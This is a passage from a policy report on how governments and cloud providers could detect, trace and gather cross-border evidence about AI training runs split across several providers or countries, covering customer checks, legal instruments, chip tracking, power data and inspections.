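The assumption about the number of providers is weaker than it looks. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, cites researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who consider fears about split training overstated. Only around a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a frontier model, even across several sites, so a government would have few companies to watch. Seferis and Fist say the exact number does not matter.

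That figure is the number of companies that could supply a whole frontier run. Many more could supply part of one, and their number grows as the parts get smaller. If providers compared their customers in pairs, ten providers would need 45 comparisons and a hundred would need 4,950. With a central body, each provider would report only once, but the body would first have to know about all hundred.

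Large companies such as OpenAI and Google now train models across several sites, so heavy traffic between two sites is no longer a reason to suspect the customer. Seferis and Fist argued that outside traffic from a workload that looks like training is suspicious, because a training run should not normally exchange any data with the outside world. They also expected the exchanges to form a recognisable pattern, because they come after a fixed number of steps. Heavy traffic between two sites can still help to connect them.

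Kryś and colleagues are also more doubtful about the pattern, because they think developers could probably disguise exchanges as infrequent as INTELLECT-1's. They believe data volumes and internet addresses might reveal a split run, but that detection would be difficult unless providers shared information. In July 2025 they judged work on KYC schemes and workload monitoring to be moving too slowly to deal with the risk. They were also unsure how likely anyone was to try structuring, and referred readers to Seferis and Fist for ways to prevent it.

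Rahman rates network operators' monitoring of internet traffic as having very low effectiveness against split runs. Cloud companies are in a better position because they can compare the traffic with what the chips are doing.

### Recognising the same customer twice

The second stage works only if a customer has the same ID at every provider. Providers normally assign their own account numbers, and one developer may rent through a parent company at one cloud and a subsidiary at another for ordinary business reasons. Accurate KYC checks at both clouds could still produce two files that do not match.

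Egan and Heim suggest that providers record the registered name, address, directors and a unique identifier, such as a tax number, for each customer that uses enough computing power. Providers would also identify the beneficial owners, meaning the people who control the company or own at least 25% of it, and, where relevant, look into anyone the customer sublets the computing power to. This would help link the parts of a run split between two subsidiaries of the same company, because their files would show the same owners even though their tax numbers differ.

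Shell companies can hide those owners. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests borrowing the stricter checks that banks use for high-risk customers, which can include commissioning an intelligence report. Checking every cloud customer this way would be far too expensive, but very few rent enough chips for a frontier run. Someone who contributed one server to a split run would escape these checks unless the rules also covered small customers.

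Egan and Heim proposed that each provider count a customer's chip-hours, with warnings at points such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. In the four-cloud run, the customer would reach only 32% at each provider, so no warning would go off. Egan and Heim expected most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it, so anyone in between would stand out. That may have been true in 2023, but the run that Marin began in 2026 is at about a quarter of the EU's threshold, and a customer of that size no longer stands out.

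### What sharing would require

To catch a developer that buys from several companies, Egan and Heim propose that providers share information about their customers. Cloud companies already exchange some information with other businesses to prevent fraud and reduce credit risk, according to *Governing Through the Cloud*. Banks can also share information about suspected money laundering with one another under Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act.

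*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites that law as a model and proposes audits of how much computing capacity each cloud provider supplies to each customer. Providers would need a platform for sharing these figures. The audits are meant to enforce US export controls, but the totals would also show whether one customer's purchases added up to a large run. The paper rates the audits as moderately effective and relatively invasive. It classes them as novel, meaning that as of September 2026, nobody was using them to verify export controls.

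Providers would not have to show each other their full customer lists. Egan and Heim mention private set intersection, a technique that finds the entries two lists have in common without revealing the rest. One version works like this:

1. Both providers convert each customer's tax number into a large number, h, by the same method.
2. The first provider raises its numbers to a secret power, a, and the second raises its own to a secret power, b. They do the arithmetic in a system where finding the secret power from the result is impractical.
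3. They exchange lists, and each applies its secret power to the numbers it receives.
4. A customer on both lists now has the same code on each, because (hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ. The other codes do not match.

This protects customers who use only one of the providers. But it finds only exact matches, so it would miss subsidiaries with different tax numbers unless the providers also compared owners. A match shows only that a customer uses both clouds, as many legitimate companies do. The providers would still have to add up the customer's chip-hours and find out whether the workloads were connected.

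Competition law is another obstacle to sharing customer information between providers. Cloud companies are rivals, and some also develop AI models that compete with their customers' models. A list of who rents how many chips, and when, would reveal much about those customers' plans. Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict sharing this information. They see a somewhat hopeful precedent in an official statement that a well-designed scheme for sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They recommend similar guidance for computing, or a law that expressly protects the exchange.

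Sending reports to a regulator or independent auditor would keep the figures away from competitors, but the recipient would have to be able to handle them. Avellar and Grunewald describe the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export controls, as short of money and reliant on outdated technology. In banking, the 2024 US federal budget allocated $229 million and 350 staff to the agency that polices financial crime. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance in 2022. A scheme for computing should cost far less if its threshold stayed high, because it would cover far fewer customers.

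Sharing the proposed KYC files would also reduce privacy. Chip-hours reveal little about a customer's code or data, but the files would contain the home addresses, birth dates and identity numbers of owners and key staff, and more people could see or leak them. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, judged KYC for cloud providers incompatible with other rules, such as those on privacy. Exchanging IDs and monthly totals, with names disclosed only when the total passed a threshold, would be easier to defend than exchanging full files.

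### The price of false alarms

Seferis and Fist assume that unnecessary inspections would cost little because only a few companies can afford frontier training. Their thresholds make this doubtful. Under the rule in the table, any customer using about 500 H100s for work that might be training would face an inspection, however much computation it used in total. A company running a busy chatbot on that many chips would reach the speed threshold in the first stage, so its workload would be classed as possible training. It would then reach the same threshold in the second stage and be inspected.

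Epoch AI counts AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million H100s worldwide, enough for about 31,000 customers of that size. The real number of customers must be much smaller, because large technology companies use many of the chips themselves. Seferis and Fist had in mind a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would raise the limit to about 5,000 H100s and make the problem correspondingly smaller.

Adding up consecutive workloads causes false alarms for a different reason, which is that it requires no evidence that the workloads are connected. If a laboratory trained five separate models in a row, each with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the total would exceed the EU's threshold even though each model used only a quarter of it. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much computation as its final training. Experiments and abandoned attempts could therefore push a customer's total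 over the threshold even if the customer trained only one model.

Better classification would help, but rare events are hard to detect without many false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly labelled 3.06% of other work as training. Suppose ten providers together had 2,000 large workloads that were not training and 20 pieces of split runs. The classifier would catch all or nearly all of the real pieces but raise about 61 false alarms, so about three out of four alarms would be false. The tests used samples of about 30 seconds, so a provider that watched a workload for weeks could probably do better, unless the classifier kept mislabelling the same unusual workload.

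Measuring a data centre's power use instead would not yet reliably show whether it is training a model. In April 2026, Ansari knew of no published study that measured how often such methods raise false alarms. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026) sets its alarm to go off for 1% of power records without training, but uses simulated records to do so. Anyone using the method would have to reset the alarm with real data, using either records known to contain no training or artificial records derived from the ones being examined.

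### Joining the pieces afterwards

Tracing a finished run is in some ways easier than detecting one in progress. An investigator who suspects a developer can ask each provider about that one customer, so the providers don't need a permanent system for sharing data on all their other customers. The investigator can also add up the chip-hours from billing records long after the run has ended.

If the model's size and number of training tokens are known, the total also gives a rough test of whether any records are missing. Suppose three clouds' records account for 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the model needed 1.26 × 10²⁵. The missing quarter could mean that there was a fourth provider, or that the chips worked more efficiently than the investigator assumed. The gap is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that records are missing.

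Without a suspect, the investigator has to connect the files through the machines' behaviour, and acting quickly matters much more because the most detailed measurements disappear first. AWS keeps hourly figures for over a year. These would be too coarse to show the individual exchanges in the four-cloud run, which would happen about every seven minutes, but they would still show how much data each cluster sent and when it started and stopped.

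Interruptions might be the best clue that the pieces belong to one run. In the original version of DiLoCo, a long failure at one cloud would leave the chips idle at the other three. If the four companies' files showed the same pauses on the same dates, that would be hard to explain as a coincidence. Decoupled DiLoCo, in which no site waits for the others, would not leave this pattern.

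## What happens when the records lie in several countries?

An investigator must obtain the records from several providers before matching them, but a company does not normally have to answer an investigator from another country.

Suppose an unknown group trains a model on three nodes from 1 January to 31 March 2026, and criminals later use the model to break into a French hospital's computers. On 1 September a prosecutor in Paris opens a case. A server that the police have seized gives her the internet address of each node:

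- The first belongs to a small firm in Texas that rents out AI chips.
- The second belongs to a German marketplace that resells time on other people's hardware.
- The third is a private contributor's own server, in a country that has no agreement on sharing evidence with the United States or any EU state.

She wants to learn who paid for each node, when it ran and what it did.

### What did the operators have to record?

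The Texas firm has whatever records it chose to collect. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule on identifying customers, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would have required every US company that rented out computing to collect each customer's name, address, e-mail addresses, phone numbers, source of payment and the IP addresses used to reach the account. For foreign customers, the company would also have had to verify the customer's identity and keep the verification records for two years after the account was closed or last used. If the rule had been in force and the customer was foreign, the Texas firm would have to keep those records until the end of March 2028.

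The proposal would also have required providers to report any foreign customer they knew was training a large model with possible uses in cyberattacks. "Knowledge" included awareness that such training was highly probable, so a provider could not avoid reporting by ignoring strong signs of it. But the department suggested that it might define such models partly by their total training compute, and a company hosting one of three nodes might honestly not know the total.

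None of this took effect. The department closed its consultation on 29 April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's timeline lists no later step. The reporting duty and the duty on foreign resellers to identify their own customers both rested on a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks for US companies rest on an older order. In March 2026 a notice in the Federal Register extended the national emergency behind that order for another year, so the department could still finalize those checks. Ansari says the 2023 order imposed identity checks and treats it as a precedent, but the order only told the department to propose them.

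During an earlier consultation, companies told the department that the data they collected varied, but most asked for an e-mail address and a payment method, so the prosecutor can probably expect those two details from Texas.

Tax law requires the German marketplace to keep its invoices for eight years, so a record of payment should survive. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires larger marketplaces that serve consumers to collect identity documents and bank details from their sellers, and to keep them for six months after the relationship ends. But the sellers here are the people who own the machines. The prosecutor is looking for the renter, who may have left only an e-mail address and a card number.

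Private contributors rarely have to keep any record of what their own servers did.

### Germany: ten days, with conditions

The prosecutor can write to the German marketplace directly. Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation (2023/1543) has let judges and prosecutors in one member state send orders to companies in another, though Denmark does not take part. *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026) describes the two kinds of order. A European Preservation Order makes a company keep specified data for 60 days, which can be extended by 30. A European Production Order makes it hand data over, normally within ten days, or within eight hours if someone's life is in danger.

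The prosecutor first seeks preservation of the data, because it is available for any criminal offence and stops the company from routinely deleting them. Once she confirms that she has issued a request for the data, the company must keep them for as long as it takes to answer.

What she can obtain depends on the type of record. The middle column shows how the definitions in the text adopted by the Council of the European Union apply to a training run.

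| Type of data | In a training run | Who can order it, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriber data | Name, address, payment details, dates of the rental | A prosecutor or judge, for any offence |
| IP addresses requested only to identify a user | Addresses behind logins | A prosecutor or judge, for any offence |
| Traffic data | Times of logins, size and destination of transfers | A judge, for offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years and some listed ones, such as attacks on computer systems |
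| Content data | Weights, code, training text | The same as for traffic data |

The Regulation does not mention chip telemetry, but it treats any digital data other than subscriber or traffic data as content. Readings of power and chip use would therefore fall under the stricter conditions, whether they count as traffic data or content. This makes it much easier for authorities to get the name on the account than evidence of what the machines were doing.

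For traffic and content data, the prosecutor usually has to notify the German authorities, which have ten days to object. They may object, for example, if the conduct is neither an offence in Germany nor on the Regulation's list of serious offences. A company that ignores a valid order risks a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover.

If all goes well, she has the renter's account details by 11 September. Several things could go wrong:

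- The Regulation covers only data that the company holds when the order arrives. It imposes no general duty to retain data, and an investigator following a live run could not use one order to collect future traffic.
- It covers services that let users communicate with each other, or that store or process data for them if storage is a "defining component". A marketplace with messaging between owners and renters qualifies easily. A firm that rents out bare chips might argue that storage is incidental.
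- It excludes financial services. To get the records of the renter's bank, she would need another instrument, such as the European Investigation Order, which allows up to 120 days.
- Each order must be necessary for a specific criminal case. The crime here is the break-in, so she has to explain why the identity of the model's developer matters to it.

Some member states also missed the deadline of 18 February 2026 for making companies name someone to receive these orders. Germany published its law on 12 March, according to the law firm Heuking (2026), but Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports significant gaps in the Netherlands and many other states. If the marketplace had been Dutch, the prosecutor might not have known where to send her order.

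### Texas: ten days or ten months

The same Regulation may apply to the Texas firm. It covers foreign companies of any size that have a significant number of users in the EU or target customers there, and it requires them to appoint a representative in the EU. Offering prices in euros or advertising in German could count as targeting, but merely having a website that Europeans can open does not.

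If the Texas firm is covered but believes US law forbids disclosure, it has ten days to object. An objection puts the order on hold while a French court weighs the conflict. US law generally stops providers from giving stored content to a foreign government without an agreement, but it lets them hand over account records voluntarily. The prosecutor may therefore get a name and billing dates by asking, but not saved weights.

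If the firm is not covered and will not help, she has to use mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to collect evidence for it. The French justice ministry sends her request to the US Department of Justice, which checks it and passes it to American prosecutors. They then obtain an order against the firm. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama estimated that requests to the United States took about ten months on average.

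Records can be deleted during a wait that long. Suppose the Texas firm deletes data on the same schedule as AWS. It would keep its logs of who created each machine for 90 days, so all of them would have been deleted by the end of June 2026, two months before the case opened. It would keep the hourly measurements for 455 days and delete them between 1 April and 29 June 2027. If a request sent on 1 September 2026 took ten months to answer, the reply would come on 1 July 2027, two days after the firm deleted the last measurement.

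An early preservation request would prevent this. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime that the United States and most EU states have joined, lets one member ask another to secure data for at least 60 days. Once the formal request for the data arrives, the data must stay in place until the authorities decide on that request. The ten months would then delay the prosecutor, but the only evidence lost would be the logs that were already gone.

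A second protocol to the convention, opened for signature in 2022, would shorten the wait. It allows an investigator to ask a foreign provider directly for subscriber information, which is due within 30 days. It also allows a government to have its order enforced abroad. The receiving country should serve the provider within 45 days, and the provider then has 20 days to produce subscriber information or 45 to produce traffic data. The total would be 65 or 90 days, instead of ten months. The protocol needs five ratifications to enter into force and had two by the end of 2023, from Serbia and Japan. It helps this prosecutor only if both France and the United States have ratified it.

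### The CLOUD Act

An American investigator would find it much easier to get records from the Texas firm. US law covers any company that offers the public computer storage or processing, so a firm that rents out bare chips clearly qualifies. With a subpoena, which does not need a judge's approval, investigators can obtain the customer's name, payment details and session times. They can also demand that the firm preserve its records for 90 days, and can renew the demand for another 90.

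The CLOUD Act of 2018 extended these powers abroad by requiring providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever it is stored. If the Texas firm had run its node in an Icelandic data centre, a US order would still cover the records.

The Act also allows agreements under which investigators in one country can send orders directly to providers in the other. An agreement with the United Kingdom took effect in October 2022 and one with Australia in January 2024. Both are limited to serious crime, and foreign investigators may not use them to target Americans or people in the United States. The EU was still negotiating its own agreement in June 2026, according to Salgado and colleagues. A prosecutor in London could therefore send an order directly to a provider in Texas, but a prosecutor in Paris could not compel an answer that way.

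Under the Act, an American court might be able to make a US company hand over its foreign subsidiary's customer file. But the 2024 proposal excluded foreign subsidiaries of US companies from its identity checks, so it would not have required the subsidiary to verify the identities in that file.

### The third country

Neither the Regulation nor the CLOUD Act applies to the private contributor. He owns the server and offers no service to the public, so there is no provider to receive an order. The prosecutor can ask the country's government for help as a courtesy, but that government has no duty to reply and no deadline. Some countries, such as China, also forbid direct cooperation. China's Data Security Law prohibits handing data stored in the country to foreign courts or police without official approval.

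Investigators would be more likely to get records from a hosting company in the same country if it also did business elsewhere. The e-Evidence Regulation covers data about services offered in the EU, wherever the data is stored. A company with many European customers could not refuse merely because the server was outside Europe, though it could object that local law prohibited disclosure.

### When nobody has committed a crime

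If there were no break-in and a regulator only suspected the developer of failing to report a training run above the EU's compute threshold, the e-Evidence Regulation would not apply. It is limited to criminal proceedings, and the AI Act punishes this failure with administrative fines. Mutual legal assistance generally needs a criminal case too. The European Commission can demand documents from the developer, but it first has to know who the developer is.

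Some US agencies can subpoena basic account records without a criminal case, but only when a law gives them that power for the matter they are investigating. Such a subpoena could be hard to justify if no US law covers the training run itself.

Some cases could involve an offence under export controls. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) says that US rules restrict the export of advanced chips but generally do not stop a foreign customer from renting the same chips remotely. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Bureau of Industry and Security control remote access as well. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, and it was awaiting a Senate vote at the end of July. Freshfields gave it a meaningful chance of becoming law, possibly as part of the annual defence bill.

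The Act would not require anyone to keep customer files, and it would restrict nothing until the bureau wrote detailed rules. But those rules could make certain rentals illegal. Wilful violations of US export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, so American prosecutors would then have a crime to cite in their requests to other countries. The number of rental firms the rules could cover is still in dispute. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from a US think tank, argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

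The Cloud Security Act, a separate bill from June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

The table compares the main instruments. "Marketplace" means one that resells other people's hardware.

| Instrument | Status | Small rental firm | Marketplace | Private contributor | Needs a crime? |
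|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US customer-identification proposal | Not finalised | Would cover US firms | Would cover US resellers | Probably not | No |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House; in the Senate at the end of July 2026 | Depends on later rules | Depends on later rules | Unlikely | No |
| CLOUD Act | In force | Yes, if under US jurisdiction | Yes, if under US jurisdiction | No | Usually, but not for every subpoena |
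| CLOUD Act agreements | In force with the UK and Australia | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, a serious one |
| e-Evidence Regulation | Applies since 18 August 2026 | If it serves the EU and storage is essential to the service | If it serves the EU and lets users communicate or store data | Usually not | Yes |
| Mutual legal assistance | In use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Generally |
| Budapest Convention's second protocol | Usable only between states that have ratified it, once in force | Probably | Probably | No | Yes |

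Mutual legal assistance is the slowest of these, but it is the only one that clearly covers private contributors. The country that receives the request uses its own police powers, which may include searching a home and seizing a server.

### How resellers lengthen an inquiry

So far the prosecutor has known which companies to ask, but if resellers are involved, she may learn the name of the next company only when the previous one replies.

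The Wall Street Journal described one such chain in November 2025. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips that US rules prevented it from importing. Aivres, a California server company and Nvidia partner, had sold the chips in 32 racks to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million. Indosat housed them in Jakarta and rented their computing power to INF Tech.

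Someone tracing a model trained on those chips could start with the sales record in California, which named Indosat. The rental contract would be in Jakarta, and the code, data and staff records probably in Shanghai, so they would have to deal with three countries in turn. The rental as reported was apparently legal, and there might therefore be no offence to justify even the first request for records.

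The 2024 proposal would not have helped much. It would have made US cloud companies drop foreign resellers that failed to identify their customers, but it defined a reseller as someone who resells time from an account with a US provider, whereas Indosat owned its machines.

The delay depends more on whether the requests can be sent together than on how many there are. If three requests take ten months each, the prosecutor waits ten months if she can send them all on the first day, but thirty if she learns whom to ask next only from each reply. In the French case, which opened five months after the run ended, the third of these successive requests would go out at month 25, when even a record kept for two years would have been deleted. A preservation order could not prevent this, because she would not yet know where to send it.

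The German marketplace could lead the prosecutor to the renter, which may be a middleman with customers of its own, and to the owner of the machine, which may hold measurements that the marketplace never received. The e-Evidence Regulation normally requires her to approach the company that controls the data rather than one that stores it for someone else. She can go straight to the company storing it if she cannot identify the controller despite reasonable efforts, or if approaching the controller might harm the investigation. According to the Regulation's preamble, finding out who controls the data can mean interpreting very complex contracts between several companies.

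Even the number of resellers is uncertain. The Commerce Department estimated that its proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 US firms. It reached the upper figure by assuming that every US telecommunications reseller might also resell computing. The industry group i2Coalition (2024) objected that the proposal's definition of a provider ignored which companies have access to customer information.

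### When more countries help

Spreading a run across borders also gives more authorities a chance to obtain a record of it. If each of three countries has an independent 60% chance of producing its file, the chance of getting at least one file is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, compared with 60% for a run in a single country. The chance of getting all three is 0.6³, or about 22%. The extra countries therefore help an investigator who needs only a name but hinder one who has to add up the total computation.

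The coordinator's records alone may be enough. INTELLECT-1 had nodes in five countries, but its coordinator, Prime Intellect, is based in San Francisco. A US order to the company could have covered the contributor list, the network membership and any saved heartbeats, without any request abroad. For Covenant-72B, a US order to Cloudflare, also an American company, could have covered the peers' storage accounts, wherever Cloudflare kept the data.

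The largest runs should be easier to pursue across borders than small ones. Heim and Pilz argued in Transformer that governments could follow the big technology companies' chip purchases even if the chips went to many sites. Companies of that size also tend to have offices and customers in the United States and the EU, so investigators in both places have someone to serve with an order. Small rental firms and private contributors are harder to pursue, but they can supply only a small part of a very large run.

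In the French case, much depends on who coordinated the three nodes. If a company in Germany did, the prosecutor can ask it for the list of participants, including whatever details the private contributor gave when he joined, and may have an answer within ten days. If the private contributor did, the list is on his server, and the records from Texas and Germany may identify only the people who rented those two nodes.

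## What evidence remains outside the providers' files?

An investigator who gets nothing from the compute providers or the coordinator can still look for the chips, which someone has to buy, house, power and keep running. A split run needs at least as many chips as one at a single site, and usually slightly more. The 70-billion-parameter example needs about 3,800 H100s in one building and roughly 4,000 across four clouds.

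### Sales records and chip registries

As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make the kinds of advanced chips that AI depends on, according to Ansari. The chips then pass through server makers and distributors, and every sale produces an invoice. Exports also produce customs data, which researchers have used to identify countries that serve as stopovers for restricted chips. But customs officials count goods in broad categories, so the data can show an unusual flow of processors through a country without showing who ended up with a particular server.

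Licensed exports leave a better record, because the seller has to apply to a government. In November 2026 the chairman of the US House Foreign Affairs Committee published information from Nvidia's and AMD's applications to sell AI chips to China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The same month, the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). A sale like the one to Indosat would now require a licence application, so the US government would have a record of it before the chips were shipped.

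Chip sales records show who owns the chips, but not who rents them. If a company trains on its own chips at four sites, its purchases can be added up just as they could for one site. If it rents from four cloud providers, the records show only the providers' purchases, which were made to serve all their customers.

A chip registry would track ownership beyond the first sale. Each chip would have a unique identifier, and its owners would report every transfer until the chip was destroyed. Ansari rates this as near-term, meaning it needs engineering work but no new science. Researchers have also suggested identifying a chip by tiny variations from its manufacture, which would be harder to fake than a serial number, but they have not yet shown that this is secure enough.

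A registry is most useful to someone who has a chip and wants to know who owns it. The French prosecutor has an internet address but no serial number. She could still ask the registry for a list of everyone who owned enough chips to run a node. By Epoch AI's count, the world has 15.7 million H100-equivalents, enough for at most about 8,300 clusters of 1,900 chips, and most of the real clusters would belong to well-known companies. But the same chips would fill nearly two million eight-chip servers like those in INTELLECT-1.

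### Checking where a chip is

Location verification uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key that never leaves the hardware and sends it back. The landmark measures the time this takes, t, and calculates:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × t / 2

Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the signal and its reply take 2 milliseconds in total, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. It is probably much closer, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed and cables rarely run straight. Using several landmarks narrows down the area further. Ansari cites a 2024 study by Brass and Aarne, who judged a software version feasible and estimated that it would need several dozen landmarks and cost less than $1 million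 over several years.

Nvidia already offers a similar tool, Fleet Intelligence, which uses measurements from the servers and communication delays to estimate where chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out its chips to use the tool. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the US Bureau of Industry and Security uses the resulting records in its audits.

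Nvidia's location-verification tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, probably around 1% of the world's supply. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement, and cites an estimate that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country, but not to distinguish two data centres in the same city.

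Congress may soon go further with the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The version that a House committee approved in March would give the department up to a year to impose the requirement (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

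In March the chip industry's trade association called the bill's demands "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet those demands, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not comment on his account, but its announcement less than three weeks later weakens the trade association's objection.

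Splitting a run does not weaken the method, because each chip reports its own location, but many chips are not covered. Nvidia's requirement leaves out the Texas firm in the French case, because it is American, and the private contributor, because he or she rents nothing out. It may or may not apply to the German marketplace, which resells time on other people's machines. The consumer graphics cards that INTELLECT-2 accepted would probably fall outside any of these schemes. A location record also doesn't show what the chip was doing or for whom, and it helps a later investigator only if someone saved it.

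### Money

When a run is split, each provider has records of only its own share, but the developer's accounts should still contain the whole cost. The larger version of the four-cloud run used 1,900 H100s at each cloud and about 16 million chip-hours in total. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, it cost about $33 million. Each cloud would have invoices for about $8 million, and the developer would have all four sets, records of the bank payments, and probably a line in its budget. Its auditors and investors may also have seen the total.

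These are ordinary business records, so they already exist and are often kept for years. But the investigator has to know whose accounts to examine. If subsidiaries signed the contracts, the full sum may appear only in the parent company's accounts.

When many contributors share a run, there may be no such total anywhere. INTELLECT-1's average contribution was about two weeks on one eight-chip server, or some 2,700 chip-hours. At the same price, that is a little over $5,000, which would hardly stand out in a small company's accounts. Runs that pay their contributors leave more evidence. Covenant-72B's rewards are recorded on a public blockchain, and contributors who wanted ordinary money would usually have had to sell their tokens, often through an exchange. Many exchanges verify their customers' identities, so their files could connect a blockchain address to a name that no cloud provider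 or coordinator had recorded.

### Electricity and satellite images

Training uses a lot of power for weeks at a time, and electricity companies already meter that power. Infrared images can also reveal the heat from an undeclared data centre. But neither meter readings nor infrared images alone are enough to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

Splitting a training run across sites makes the power use at each one less conspicuous. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the four-cloud run draws about 10.6 megawatts in total but only 2.7 megawatts at each site. An INTELLECT-1 node needs about 11 kilowatts, roughly what a home charger for an electric car uses. Even a large model's training can be hard to notice if it is slow enough. Ansari cites 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day for the language model BLOOM,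 an average of 150 kilowatts.

Rented chips are even harder to pick out, because they usually share a building with other customers' machines and the building's meter measures them all together. Satellite images have the same problem, because the outside of the building doesn't change when a cloud company rents existing servers to a new customer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts satellite images among the less robust kinds of evidence, useful only as a supplement to others.

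Transformer was more optimistic in March 2025, arguing that even the separate sites of a frontier run would be too big to hide, and that joining them would take large amounts of fibre-optic cable, whose construction governments could easily track. The sites of a frontier run would still be too big to hide. Companies such as Meta, whose data centres exchange gradients at every step, would still need that much cable, but DiLoCo can use existing connections.

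### People who know about the run

A large training run needs engineers, managers and accountants, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, with precedents in other fields. It is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are.

When a run is split across providers, more people probably know something about it, but most of them know less. A technician at one of four clouds may know only that a customer keeps 1,900 chips busy and sends out a lot of data. Someone on the developer's staff would know about all four clouds. INTELLECT-1's contributors knew what they had joined, but they had nothing to report because that run was public and legal.

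The United States may soon pay for some of this information. The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would give whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the fines collected for export violations they helped expose. Whistleblowers would not have to be U.S. citizens. They could report anonymously, although the government could require their names before paying them. The Commerce Department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible. An employee whose employer retaliated could sue for reinstatement and twice the lost pay.

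The bill is not yet law. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), an announcement from Sen. Mark Warner's office. The bill-tracking page *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (wtfvote.us) lists its latest status as "Held at the desk" and reports that a House committee approved a separate version 43 to 1 in April. Neither version is among the three chip bills that Faisal lists as joining the defence bill, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it acts first.

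Even if the act passes, it will cover export violations, not training runs. An employee who revealed that a developer had concealed a training run above the European Union's threshold would earn nothing under it unless the chips had also been exported illegally.

### Inspections

Inspectors can visit a data centre today if they have the legal power or the owner's consent. Nvidia already checks customers' sites after delivery to confirm that its chips are where they should be. Inspections designed to catch owners who deceive the inspectors are not yet feasible, according to research that Ansari reviews.

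The Chip Security Act lists "periodic on-site audits" among the measures the Commerce Department could choose. Rehman argues that inspections should instead happen at random or at very short notice, as they do at nuclear sites.

Splitting a run across data centres gives inspectors more places to visit, but also more chances to find part of the run. Suppose they visit a random 5% of all data centres each year. If a run is in one building, they have a 5% chance of visiting it. If it is spread over eight buildings, as INTELLECT-1 may have been, the chance that they visit at least one is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. They would still have to notice the right server, which might be one among thousands.

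A visit to even a single DiLoCo node could be valuable, because the node may hold a saved copy of the whole model. An inspector authorized only to count chips would need further authority to open the files.

### How the layers fit together

Baker and colleagues studied how countries could check one another's compliance with an AI agreement. They propose six largely independent layers of evidence, so that a weakness in one doesn't necessarily undermine the others. The last column applies their scheme to a training run split across providers.

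| Layer | What it would provide | In a split run |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Traces of what each chip did | Each chip still keeps its own |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Every site needs its own tap |
| Analog sensors | Measurements such as power use | Every site needs its own sensors |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | More people know, but most know less |
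| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | More accounts to compare |
| National intelligence | Information from informants, hacking and intercepted signals | More traffic between sites to intercept |

The inspectors would use the sensors alongside a small, trusted cluster. A developer would declare what its chips had done, and the cluster would repeat parts of that work to check the results. The inspectors would then add up the computation in all the declared work and compare the total with an estimate based on the power readings. If a site's readings implied 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP but the declared work needed only 3 × 10²⁴, the developer would have to explain the difference.

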